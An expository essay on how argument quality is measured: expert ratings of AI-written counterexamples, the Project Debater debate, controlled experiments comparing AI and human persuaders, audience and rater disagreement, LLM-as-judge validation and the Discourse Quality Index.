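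In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) collected expert ratings of arguments that depend almost entirely on intuitions. They started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "A friend is a person you like who also likes you". A language model had to describe a case that the definition got wrong, another instance of a model repaired the definition, and the cycle repeated. The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 of the counterexamples written by Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, without knowing which round each one came from.

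On average, the five raters accepted 32% of the counterexamples as valid. Pairs of raters gave the same verdict 57% to 78% of the time, but two people who each accepted 32% at random would agree 56% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.10 and 0.38. When the raters scored each counterexample's importance from 1 to 5, correlations between pairs ranged from 0.23 to 0.52. All five work at the same university, which evidently doesn't guarantee agreement.

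Opus 4.5 judged the same 60 counterexamples and accepted 60% of them. Its verdict differed from a human's in 108 of 300 comparisons, and in 96 of those Opus accepted a counterexample that the human had rejected. Yet Opus agreed with the humans' majority verdict at a kappa of 0.42, better than any two humans agreed with each other, though a majority verdict is easier to match because it contains less noise than one person's. Opus accepted many of the same counterexamples as the humans but was more lenient.

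Opus's lower bar also affects the other results, because Drucker and Mahowald used it as the judge. When models from three companies took turns for 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but its rated accuracy stopped improving after the second round. The share of counterexamples judged valid fell from 48% to 9%. Drucker and Mahowald treat such percentages as upper limits on the share that people would accept.

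The low human agreement in Drucker and Mahowald's study doesn't refute Cooper and colleagues, because the two studies used different methods. Drucker and Mahowald asked for yes-or-no judgments, which turn a slight difference near the borderline into a full disagreement, and they measured agreement without a round of discussion. Their texts also had very little context. But the individual cases suggest that the kind of argument mattered too.

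All five raters accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to "A game is an activity done for fun", because poker is clearly still a game when a player isn't enjoying it. They also all rejected a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. This example was meant to show that neighbours needn't be in "close proximity", but two miles can be close in the country.

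Five raters disagreed about a counterexample to the definition of accusing as saying that someone did something wrong. In the counterexample, a mother tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted it, and one thought the definition already covered the case. The fifth pointed out that the definition was ambiguous because it could require the speaker to *say* that the act was wrong, or only to mention an act that *was* wrong. One more sentence in the definition would probably settle this dispute, as Cooper and colleagues would expect.

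More context would help less with the dispute over children's make-believe without fixed rules. Opus offered it as a counterexample, a game that the definition wrongly excluded. Four of the five raters said it isn't a game, and the fifth thought it plausible that it is. The raters understood the counterexample, but to grade it they had to decide what counts as a game, which was the question the definition was supposed to answer.

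## Does changing people's minds show that an argument is good?

Researchers can measure whether an argument changes people's minds instead of asking raters to grade it. A good argument should change the views of at least some of the people who hear it, and measuring this requires no rubric or panel of experts. In some public debates, the audience votes before and after, and the side that gains more votes wins.

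### Project Debater against Harish Natarajan

On 11 February 2019, IBM put a computer system called Project Debater on a San Francisco stage against Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world universities championships. The motion was "We should subsidize preschools". Project Debater, which drew on a collection of some 400 million newspaper articles, argued for it, and Natarajan argued against. Both had 15 minutes to prepare. CTV News' *Human wins debate against IBM computer (according to humans)* gives the votes:

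| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For subsidies (Project Debater) | 79% | 62% | −17 points |
| Against subsidies (Natarajan) | 13% | 30% | +17 points |
| Undecided | 8% | 8% | 0 |

So Natarajan won. Government Technology's *Human Bests IBM's Project Debater AI in Public Showdown* reports that about 700 people attended and 416 of them voted both times. That makes the net shift about 70 people.

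The audience also answered a second question, "Which one of the two debaters better enriched your knowledge?", and Project Debater won easily. VentureBeat's *IBM's AI takes on world-class debater in argument about preschool* (2019) puts the result at more than 50% to about 20%, and Synced (2019) at almost 60% to 20%. Government Technology puts Natarajan ahead, which is probably an error. Noam Slonim, who led the project, said in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that the system did better on knowledge in almost all its debates with people. VentureBeat also seems to be wrong in calling the contest to change minds a draw, with 17% moving each way, because the votes show a net movement of 17 points towards Natarajan.

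The two results are compatible, because a listener can learn a lot from one speaker and still think the other has the better case. Project Debater cited many studies on how preschool improves health, education and crime rates. Natarajan argued that the money could do more for the poorest children if the state spent it elsewhere, and most of those studies aren't relevant to that point. Project Debater dismissed it by saying that the state budget is big, and Natarajan replied that he would love to live in a world where the state could pay for everything. Anyone grading the speeches for cogency might well have agreed with the vote, since evidence that a policy has benefits isn't sufficient to show that it is the best use of the money.

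The vote also put Project Debater at a disadvantage. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) point out in *An autonomous debating system* that it had only 21% of the audience left to convince, while Natarajan had 87%. Natarajan gained 17 points, about a fifth of what was available to him. To gain as much, Project Debater would have had to convert four out of every five people who didn't already agree with it.

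Project Debater had little room to gain support, but that doesn't explain why it lost 17 points. Popular positions may tend to lose support once an audience hears the other side. Open to Debate, the debate series whose host moderated the event (then called Intelligence Squared US), found this pattern across 119 of its debates. But the pattern was strongest for science and technology motions. On economic and political motions, popular positions were as likely to gain support as to lose it, and preschool subsidies belong in that group. Counting only people with an opinion, the winning side in these debates gained 10.3 points on average. Natarajan gained about 18 by the same measure, so weak support among the majority probably doesn't explain all of his gain.

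Even so, we can't tell from the vote why people changed their minds. They heard both speakers, so they could have been responding to a good point from Natarajan or a bad one from Project Debater. The figures are also net changes, so they would have been the same if another tenth of the audience had switched sides in each direction. And there was no comparison group, such as people who voted twice without hearing the debate.

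### From votes to controlled experiments

For a while, OpenAI used a simpler test based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite strangers to change their mind. According to OpenAI's system card for the o1 model (2024), models wrote replies to posts from the forum, and human evaluators rated the persuasiveness of these replies and real human ones without knowing which were which. A model's score was how often its reply beat a human's. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, so the test lost its main purpose at OpenAI.

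The test had two weaknesses. Evaluators judged how persuasive a reply was, which is closer to a rubric score for "effectiveness" than to a change of mind. The test also compared models with ordinary forum replies, which are easy to beat. Once a model beats most of them, its ranking is little help in predicting whether it could beat an expert.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, dealt with both problems. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, mostly on ten British policy questions. The first three experiments follow the same steps:

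1. Participants rate how far they agree with a policy stance, using three scales from 0 to 100 that the researchers average. This records where each person started, so nobody counts as persuaded merely for agreeing at the end.
2. Software assigns each participant at random to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation. Without this step, the people who chose to talk to an AI might have been easier to persuade in the first place.
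3. The participant and the persuader exchange text messages for two to ten turns. Nobody tells participants whether their partner is human, which limits the effect of their feelings about AI, although some will guess. The platform blocks copying and pasting, so the human persuaders can't paste in a chatbot's answers.
4. Participants rate the same stance again.
5. The researchers compare these ratings with those of the control group, who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. People sometimes change an answer just because someone asks twice, or because they have had a pleasant conversation. Both should happen in the control group too, so the comparison removes them.

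Suppose two groups both start with an average rating of 50. The first group averages 64 after a persuasive conversation, and the second averages 51 after a chat about something else. The persuasive effect is the 13-point difference between the groups, not the first group's full 14-point rise. The actual analysis also adjusts for each person's first rating, the policy question and how many earlier conversations the person had.

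Two problems can remain after all five steps. People who dislike a conversation may leave before the second rating, and in two of the experiments the dropout rate differed between groups. The rate was only about 4% to 5%, though, and the AI persuaders still came out ahead when Hackenburg and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could have changed the result. Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. A rating taken minutes after the conversation can't rule this out, but one taken months later is better evidence.

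### AI against expert persuaders

The human persuaders and the AI models tried to persuade participants in separate conversations about the same ten policy stances, rather than debating each other. The humans ranged from ordinary survey workers to debating champions, and most could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Experience and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
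|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Best performers in a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | The same, plus about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

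All the elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten stances, picking ones they expected to argue well. The AI persuaders, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, still beat them by 4.6 points. The best of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average.

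In the coaching study, 43 of the debaters came back to practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims that a fact-checker could test. But their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance. The lead in the table's last row comes from a comparison with the AI in the same study. By that measure, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching, so the gap seems to have narrowed, but it didn't close.

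The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. The limited version was 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal one, and its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

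The lead also depended on participants' initial views. The unrestricted AI led human persuaders by 8.7 points among participants fairly opposed to the stance (at the 25th percentile of initial agreement) and by 3.7 among those fairly favourable (at the 75th). This is probably partly because people who already agree can't move far, a problem Project Debater also had. Of the participants who began opposed, 48% supported the stance after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

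Knowledge of the issue made a smaller difference, with the AI leading by 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. If the AI had been winning mainly with claims that informed people would not accept, the drop would probably have been larger. Of the 14 characteristics that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the other 12 made no reliable difference. A score still depends on both the argument and the audience, but in these experiments the AI came out ahead with almost every audience.

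### Better arguments or more of them?

The test of the limited AI is the closest these experiments come to comparing quality with quantity held fixed. The limited AI was the same kind of model with the same instructions to provide information, so it should have understood the issues at least as well. The AI's lead disappeared at 55 words a message, but some of it should have remained if it had come from choosing better reasons.

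The comparison isn't perfectly even, because conversations with the limited AI averaged 6.4 turns and those with the coached debaters averaged 4.7. The AI therefore probably wrote about 350 words per conversation, compared with about 280 for the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues also changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which matters more. A long reply that arrives instantly might persuade people because it contains more, or because they have less time to think of objections.

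The researchers' own explanation is the number of checkable claims. The AI made about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when it had to be brief. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants' opinions of their partner also fit this explanation. When the AI had to be brief, they rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale and said they had learned about 12 points less. Their enjoyment and sense that it understood them fell by only 6 or 7 points.

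But the debaters' results suggest that claims aren't all equally persuasive. Coaching raised their total by about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The limited AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. So either the debaters chose their claims better, or part of their effect came from things a fact-checker can't count, such as a principle or a direct reply to a worry. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared humans and AI at the same number of claims, with the limited AI included, the humans came out 1.4 points ahead, though this could be chance. Persuasive effect may therefore partly reflect an argument's quality, but in the main comparison the number of claims far outweighed it.

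The number of claims can also affect an argument's quality, since one relevant fact is often not enough to make an argument cogent. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three ways extra claims might persuade. Each claim might add a little support, which is how evidence should work. A longer list might be more likely to include the one point a given reader cares about, which is also reasonable. Or readers might take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the items. Their data don't show which of these happens. If the claims are true, only the third would clearly make persuasive effect a bad measure of argument quality.

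### Do the claims have to be true?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed evidence, from an earlier set of experiments in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. The procedure was much the same, with ratings before and after and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked out 466,769 checkable claims, and another version with web search scored each one from 0 to 100 for accuracy. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

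Each model received one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The instruction to focus on facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. On average, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

Most of the claims were accurate. The checker scored 81% of them above 50 out of 100. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

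| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence | Rose | Fell from 78% to 62% |
| Using that version instead of the August 2024 one | Rose by 3.5 points | Fell by 12.5 points |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best | Rose by 2.3 points | Fell by 2.2 points |
| Training a model to copy successful conversations | No clear change | Rose by 4.9 points |

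The last two rows come from open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1. For the third row, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies each time and sent the one that a "reward model", trained on earlier conversations, predicted would change the participant's mind the most. Nobody told the system to make false claims, but choosing replies for persuasiveness alone produced slightly more of them. In the 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be the most persuasive, the AI made 22 claims on average, and about 30% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, it averaged 5.6 claims, and 16% were inaccurate.

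This pattern could mean that false claims persuade better than true ones, perhaps because people or models inventing claims can choose the most convenient ones. Or models that produce many claims quickly might just make more mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the first explanation by telling one large Llama model to use made-up information. Inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and persuasion, if anything, fell slightly. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the instruction barely changed the model's accuracy. But they also found that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive.

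So the false claims are probably a side effect of making many claims. That is reassuring about the models' tactics, but it also means that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, which makes persuasion a worse measure of argument quality. The 2026 experiments provided more direct evidence of this. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants' sense of having learned a lot.

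That last result also casts doubt on the knowledge question from 2019. The audience said Project Debater had enriched their knowledge, but nobody tested what they knew. Audiences will probably say they learned a lot from a speaker who cites many studies, whether or not the studies exist.

### Is persuasive effect a fair measure?

Measuring how much people change their minds is useful because nobody has to decide beforehand what a good argument looks like. This avoids the blind spots of a single rater and the gaps in a written checklist. Canvassers, debate champions and chatbots can all be compared in the same units, and with thousands of participants the random error is small.

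Persuasion experiments can also measure what people do, not just the views they report on a scale from 0 to 100. In the fourth of the 2026 experiments, participants talked to either an AI or one of 18 professional fundraisers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. People gave up real money, though not much, but their decision to donate is only indirect evidence that they judged the argument sound.

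The evidence on tactics also supports using persuasion to measure argument quality, because people in the 2025 experiments seem to have responded mostly to things that looked like evidence rather than to charm. Telling the model to use facts worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to what other people think. Moral reframing, which ties the stance to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views, both did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point to the persuasive effect.

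This is also relevant to the worry about flattery, although none of the eight instructions asked a model to flatter anyone. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the fundraisers, so warmth may have helped. But warmth doesn't seem to be the main cause of the AI's lead on political questions, since restricting the AI lowered its ratings for argument more than its ratings for warmth. The result could be different for a model trained mainly to please its users.

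The objection to this measure is that people were responding to what looked like evidence and couldn't tell which of it was true. The same method can therefore produce high scores for incompatible conclusions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots persuaded people to give up conspiracy theories, and others in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt them. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes another experiment, in which researchers assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. There can be cogent arguments for both candidates, so high scores on both sides needn't mean the measure is faulty. But it is much harder to defend a score that goes up when people start to believe a false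 conspiracy theory.

Most of the change doesn't last, either. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Any lasting effect makes it less likely that participants were merely being polite to the researchers. But a rating taken straight after the conversation gives little information about what people conclude after they have had time to think and hear other views.

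Researchers can fix some of these faults by limiting every persuader to the same number of words, as the 2026 experiments nearly did, and by checking the claims and reporting their accuracy alongside the persuasive effect. A high persuasion score for a short text with no false claims would be fairly good evidence that people find its reasons strong.

It would still leave out an opponent's rebuttal, which is what hurt Project Debater most. In the 2025 and 2026 experiments, each conversation had only one persuader, and nobody else could point out a false statistic or say that ten true ones missed the point. Project Debater also relied on presenting many facts, but it had to debate Natarajan. It was a far weaker system than the 2026 models, so its defeat doesn't show that they would lose to him. But his reply about the budget gave the audience a reason to discount much of what they had just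 learned, and a participant alone with a chatbot has to think of such a reply without help.

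## How do the audience and the setting change the score?

An economist in Project Debater's audience might have thought of Natarajan's point about the budget without his help, and would have been less impressed by a list of studies showing that preschool works. So careful listeners can score the same speech differently. The speech may have a single quality that some listeners judge better than others, or its quality may depend on the audience, in which case one overall score is a mistake.

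### One audience or many?

Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca discussed this choice in *The New Rhetoric* (1958). A *particular audience* is a specific group, such as the farmers at a village meeting, and a speaker can start from whatever that group already believes. The *universal audience* is all reasonable people. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca call an argument persuasive if it is meant to work only for a particular audience, and convincing if it is meant to win the agreement of every reasonable person. For example, telling railway workers that a higher fuel tax will bring them more passengers is at best persuasive, while arguing that drivers should pay for the harm they do to other people's health is an attempt to convince.

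Nobody can poll the universal audience. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca accept that speakers have to imagine it, and that people in different cultures imagine it differently. Critics reply that the universal audience is then just the theorist's own idea of a reasonable person. A panel of economists might imagine someone who adds up costs and benefits, while clergy might imagine someone who first asks what people owe the poor. Cooper and colleagues' raters have a similar problem, since they have to imagine a reader who found the position compelling.

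I think the objection rules out treating the universal audience as a neutral judge, but the idea is still useful. If someone says that any reasonable person would accept a premise, others can test this by looking for reasonable people who reject it. Some parts of a score also shouldn't depend on the audience, such as whether GPT-4.1's emissions figure is right. But whether the speech starts from acceptable premises and answers the objections that matter can differ between groups.

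### How much do listeners' own views matter?

On the website debate.org, pairs of users debated in writing and other users voted on who did better. For *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2018) collected 67,315 of these debates and 198,759 votes. They tested whether the text of a debate or the voter's own beliefs better predicted each vote. For the test on politics, they used debates between a liberal and a conservative, and counted only voters who identified as one or the other.

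| Basis for predicting which debater a voter gave more points | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the side that wins more often | 50.9% |
| Features of the debaters' language | 59.6% |
| Whether the voter shares a debater's ideology | 80.4% |
| Language and ideology together | 81.8% |
| The most that anyone could achieve from the text alone | 75.4% |

The last row is a limit because a program that sees only the text must make the same prediction for everyone who voted on a debate. If three voters prefer one side and two prefer the other, it can be right about at most three of the five. The language features behind the 59.6% were crude, such as counts of links, exclamation marks and polite phrases, so that figure isn't good evidence that reasoning matters little. The 75.4% limit is more informative because it applies to any grader who gives each debate a single verdict, however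 well the grader understands the arguments. Predictions based only on the voters' ideology exceed that limit.

The votes alone don't show whether the voters were biased. Voters could see the debaters' profiles, so some may simply have backed their own side. But a conservative voter may also have found a conservative debater's premises more acceptable, in which case the argument really was better for that audience.

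The result was different for religion. In religious debates, Durmus and Cardie looked only at voters who had changed their position, and tried to predict which debater had convinced them. Predictions based on shared religious belief were right 65.4% of the time, and so were predictions based on two features of the language. People who change their minds may pay more attention to the text, or religious debates may differ from others.

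Personality seems to matter less than prior views. For *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) gave 637 online workers a ten-item personality test. Workers marked their view on topics such as abortion or the death penalty on a slider from −5 to 5, then marked it again after reading either a short balanced summary of both sides or a short factual or emotional exchange from an internet forum. The balanced summaries moved people by 0.50 points if they had started near one end of the scale and by 0.62 if they hadn't. The forum exchanges moved them by 0.27 to 0.39. These figures probably include some noise, since Lukin and colleagues don't describe a control group and few people will put a slider in exactly the same place twice.

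They then trained a program to predict whether each person would move far in one direction, far in the other, or not much.

| Text | F1 without personality | F1 with personality | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced summary | 0.51 | 0.52 | 57% | 58% |
| Factual exchange | 0.46 | 0.49 | 49% | 50% |
| Emotional exchange | 0.44 | 0.56 | 53% | 56% |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the program's predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds. For emotional exchanges, the program classified only 3% more of the responses correctly, despite the seemingly large jump in F1. So an emotional argument's effect may depend somewhat on who reads it, while a balanced summary's effect hardly depends on personality. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, too, starting attitude and knowledge were the only listener characteristics that reliably changed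 the AI's lead.

### Newspaper editorials and readers' politics

In *Challenge or Empower* (2018), El Baff, Wachsmuth and colleagues asked 12 liberal and 12 conservative Americans to read New York Times editorials from 2005 to 2007. Three liberals and three conservatives read each of the 1,000 editorials, without seeing the headline or the newspaper's name, and reported whether it had challenged or reinforced their view.

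| Reported effect | Liberal readers | Conservative readers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced their view | 65% | 46% |
| No effect | 24% | 43% |
| Challenged their view | 11% | 12% |

The left-leaning newspaper challenged conservatives no more often than liberals. The main difference is that it more often had no effect on conservatives. Readers changed their position in 68 of the 6,000 readings. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement that Wachsmuth and colleagues used for their experts, was 0.32 among liberals, 0.29 among conservatives and 0.16 for everyone together. Politics therefore explains some of the disagreement, but people with similar politics also disagreed a lot.

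El Baff and colleagues use these reports to define a high-quality editorial as one that challenges one group and reinforces the other, or challenges both. For example, an editorial on the police shooting of Sean Bell, an unarmed man in Queens, challenged the conservatives and reinforced the liberals. Each group had a majority view on 770 of the editorials, and only 41 of those met this standard.

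One way of scoring editorials gives a rather low quality rating to those that reinforce one group's view and have no effect on the other group, because they widen the gap between the two. Avoiding a wider gap is a reasonable goal for a newspaper in a divided country, but it isn't a measure of reasoning. A cogent editorial would get a low score if its opponents had already heard its best points and decided that other things mattered more.

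### What an average leaves out

Suppose two farmers and two commuters rate three speeches about the fuel tax from 1 to 5.

| | Farmer 1 | Farmer 2 | Commuter 1 | Commuter 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech A | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Speech B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Speech C | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Speeches A and B have the same mean score, but A is the better choice for an audience of commuters and the worse choice for farmers. Speech C has the same four scores as A, and therefore the same spread, but its average is 3 in each group. Occupation explains all the disagreement about A and none of it about C. Raters could disagree about C because of other differences between them or because someone misread the speech. Readers therefore need to know who gave each score as well as how spread out the scores are.

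*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* recommends keeping each rater's judgement, an approach called perspectivism. Under this approach, several ratings of the same argument can all be valid, and a model can learn to predict the range of ratings instead of a single correct one. This protects minority views, which a majority vote can remove. But only 24 of the 103 collections of rated arguments in the review include individual ratings. In three collections, the researchers excluded raters who disagreed with the others, which raises the agreement figures but may remove a real difference of opinion.

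The review also compares three kinds of raters on the 304 arguments that Wachsmuth and colleagues' experts had scored. Agreement on overall quality, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.44 among the experts, 0.23 among students new to the field and 0.14 among online workers. It was 0.13 when the experts and students were pooled. The review also calculates that a model that had learned the experts' average scores perfectly would miss the students' averages by 0.69 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 3. An AI judge trained on experts' scores will therefore probably predict students' scores poorly, however well it learns the experts' scores.

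The main weakness of perspectivism is that it doesn't show which disagreements are worth preserving. The students may have had a different but valid idea of quality, or they may have misunderstood the task. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* acknowledges that researchers are only starting to develop ways to tell valid disagreement from error. A simple check would be to ask the same people to rate the same arguments again a few weeks later. If a farmer gives speech A a 1 and then a 4, the first score probably didn't reflect a stable view.

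### When one rater could defend several scores

A single rater can also think that either of two scores would be fair. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study what happens when researchers make raters choose one anyway. They call a rating task indeterminate if an item can have more than one correct rating. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an earlier workshop paper, names two causes, ambiguity and vagueness. An instruction is ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to work out what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept. "Is this a good opening speech?" is vague because "good" could mean well reasoned or likely to win.

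Indeterminacy matters most when researchers test an AI judge against people. Suppose the researchers ask whether each of two speeches answers the most important objection. For speech D, every human rater thinks only "no" is defensible. For speech E, every rater thinks "yes" and "no" are both defensible, because it's unclear which objection is most important, but they all choose "no" if they have to pick one.

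| | Speech D | Speech E | Matches with the single answers | Defensible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters, one answer allowed | No | No | | |
| Human raters, all defensible answers | No | Yes or no | | |
| AI judge X | No | Yes | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| AI judge Y | Yes | No | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

With one answer per rater, X and Y look equally good, but only Y gave an answer that the raters thought was wrong. Researchers who collected only single answers couldn't discover this later, because the human answers to D and E look the same. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, even if raters make no mistakes, nobody can recover their full sets of defensible answers from their single answers unless the form has a separate option for each possible set. In this example, adding a "both are defensible" option would be enough.

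*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* compares ways of choosing AI judges, using 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using all the answers that raters considered reasonable. In the study's simulations, the usual method chose bad judges most often when people and models leaned in opposite directions on items they were unsure about. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than any other change tested.

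That 31% is the worst case, and the earlier version's detailed example is about whether online comments are toxic, so the loss for ratings of arguments could be larger or smaller. But the problem seems likely to affect them too. If Cooper and colleagues' raters had each given a range for the critique of forced relocation, such as 0.3 to 0.6, we would know whether they disagreed or had just chosen different points in overlapping ranges.

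### What is the argument for?

A rater who knows the audience may still not know what the speaker is trying to do. Walton and Krabbe distinguish six main types of dialogue, including the inquiry and the quarrel, and each requires something different from a speech on the fuel tax.

| Type of dialogue | Aim | What the fuel-tax speech would need |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | To settle a difference of opinion | Reasons that start from what the other side accepts |
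| Inquiry | To establish what is true | Evidence on how far fuel use falls when the price rises |
| Deliberation | To decide what to do | A comparison with other policies, such as charging drivers by the mile |
| Negotiation | To make a deal between competing interests | An offer, such as a fixed rebate for rural drivers |
| Information-seeking | To get information from someone who has it | Accurate answers, including inconvenient ones |
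| Quarrel | To beat the opponent | An attack that hurts |

GPT-4.1's promise of rebates for poorer households would get different scores in different types of dialogue. In a persuasion dialogue, it is a sensible answer to an objection. In a deliberation, it is incomplete because the people deciding need to know what the rebates would cost. In a negotiation, it is worth something only if the speaker can keep it. Raters who imagine different types of dialogue could therefore score the speech differently even if they agree about its content.

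### A score made for deliberation

Political scientists have a score designed for deliberation, the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003. It draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that people who make decisions together owe one another reasons. A coder scores each contribution to a debate separately on six dimensions. *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis (Liu, 2026), adapts three of these dimensions for debates in the British House of Commons.

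| Dimension | Lowest score | Middle scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0: a bare assertion | 1: one weak premise; 2: a recognisable argument with an identifiable premise | 3: several premises with explicit links |
| Respect for groups | 0: insults or stereotypes a social group | 1: mentions a group neutrally | 2: affirms a group's dignity, standing or contribution |
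| Counterarguments | 0: ignores opposing positions | 1: mentions one without a real reply | 2: engages with the reasons for one |

The fuel-tax speech would probably get a 3 for justification and a 2 for counterarguments, since it links several premises and offers rebates to address the worry about poorer households. Its revenue problem wouldn't lower its scores, because these criteria measure whether a speaker gives connected reasons, not whether the reasons are consistent or true. The DQI is useful for judging whether someone takes part in a deliberation properly, but it doesn't measure whether their argument is sound.

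The other three dimensions are participation, content of justification and constructive politics. Liu leaves them out, and the reasons are also objections to the full index:

- Participation depends mostly on the rules of the meeting, such as who gives people their turn to speak, so it isn't a quality of a single speech.
- Content of justification gives the highest marks for appeals to the common good, and theorists disagree about whether it should. A farmer who says the tax would ruin her could score lower than a minister who talks about the national interest, though her reason may be just as relevant to the decision.
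- Constructive politics tends to give nearly everyone the lowest score in a hostile party debate, where speakers rarely propose compromises.

Two trained coders, one of them Liu, scored 200 contributions on public safety. Their agreement by Gwet's AC1, a relative of kappa, was 0.78 for justification, 0.94 for respect and 0.48 for counterarguments. The figure for respect should be read with caution, because AC1 can stay high when almost every item gets the same score, and most speeches may have mentioned groups neutrally. A set of four language models agreed with Liu's scores at 0.74, 0.89 and 0.48 on the same three criteria. Agreement on counterarguments was equally low in both comparisons, and Liu thinks the wording of the criteria is the likely cause. It may be hard to tell a dismissive mention of an opponent's view from a short reply to it.

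### What the audience already knows

The same point can also lose value during a debate. The first speaker to suggest rebates gives the audience something to consider, but the fifth adds almost nothing, even if both use the same words. A coder who applies the DQI to each speech separately could give both speakers the same marks for justification.

Scores based on readers' reactions have the opposite problem. El Baff and colleagues told readers to report no effect if an editorial contained nothing new and noteworthy for or against their view. A reader who follows politics closely would report fewer effects than one who doesn't, even if both thought equally well of the reasoning. This could explain some of the difference between liberals and conservatives, although El Baff and colleagues didn't measure how much each group knew about the issues.

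Whether familiarity should lower a score depends on what the score is for. A philosophy student may be impressed by an argument against free will that her teacher has heard many times. The argument is equally cogent for both if they accept the same premises, but it helps only the student. Under Cooper and colleagues' rule about "priced in" points, the score depends on what the position's author must already know, not on how much each rater has read.

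### Choosing and describing the audience

The easiest remedy is to tell raters who the speech is for, what kind of dialogue it belongs to, and what everyone has already heard. This should reduce disagreement between raters who would otherwise imagine different listeners. It won't help if raters have the wrong idea of that audience, and some may ignore the instruction and judge by their own opinions. *The Moral Debater* (2022), a study of machine-written arguments that appeal to moral values, looked into this with a follow-up questionnaire, which asked six raters whether their own views, their own knowledge or other people's views had mattered most when they judged an argument's effectiveness.

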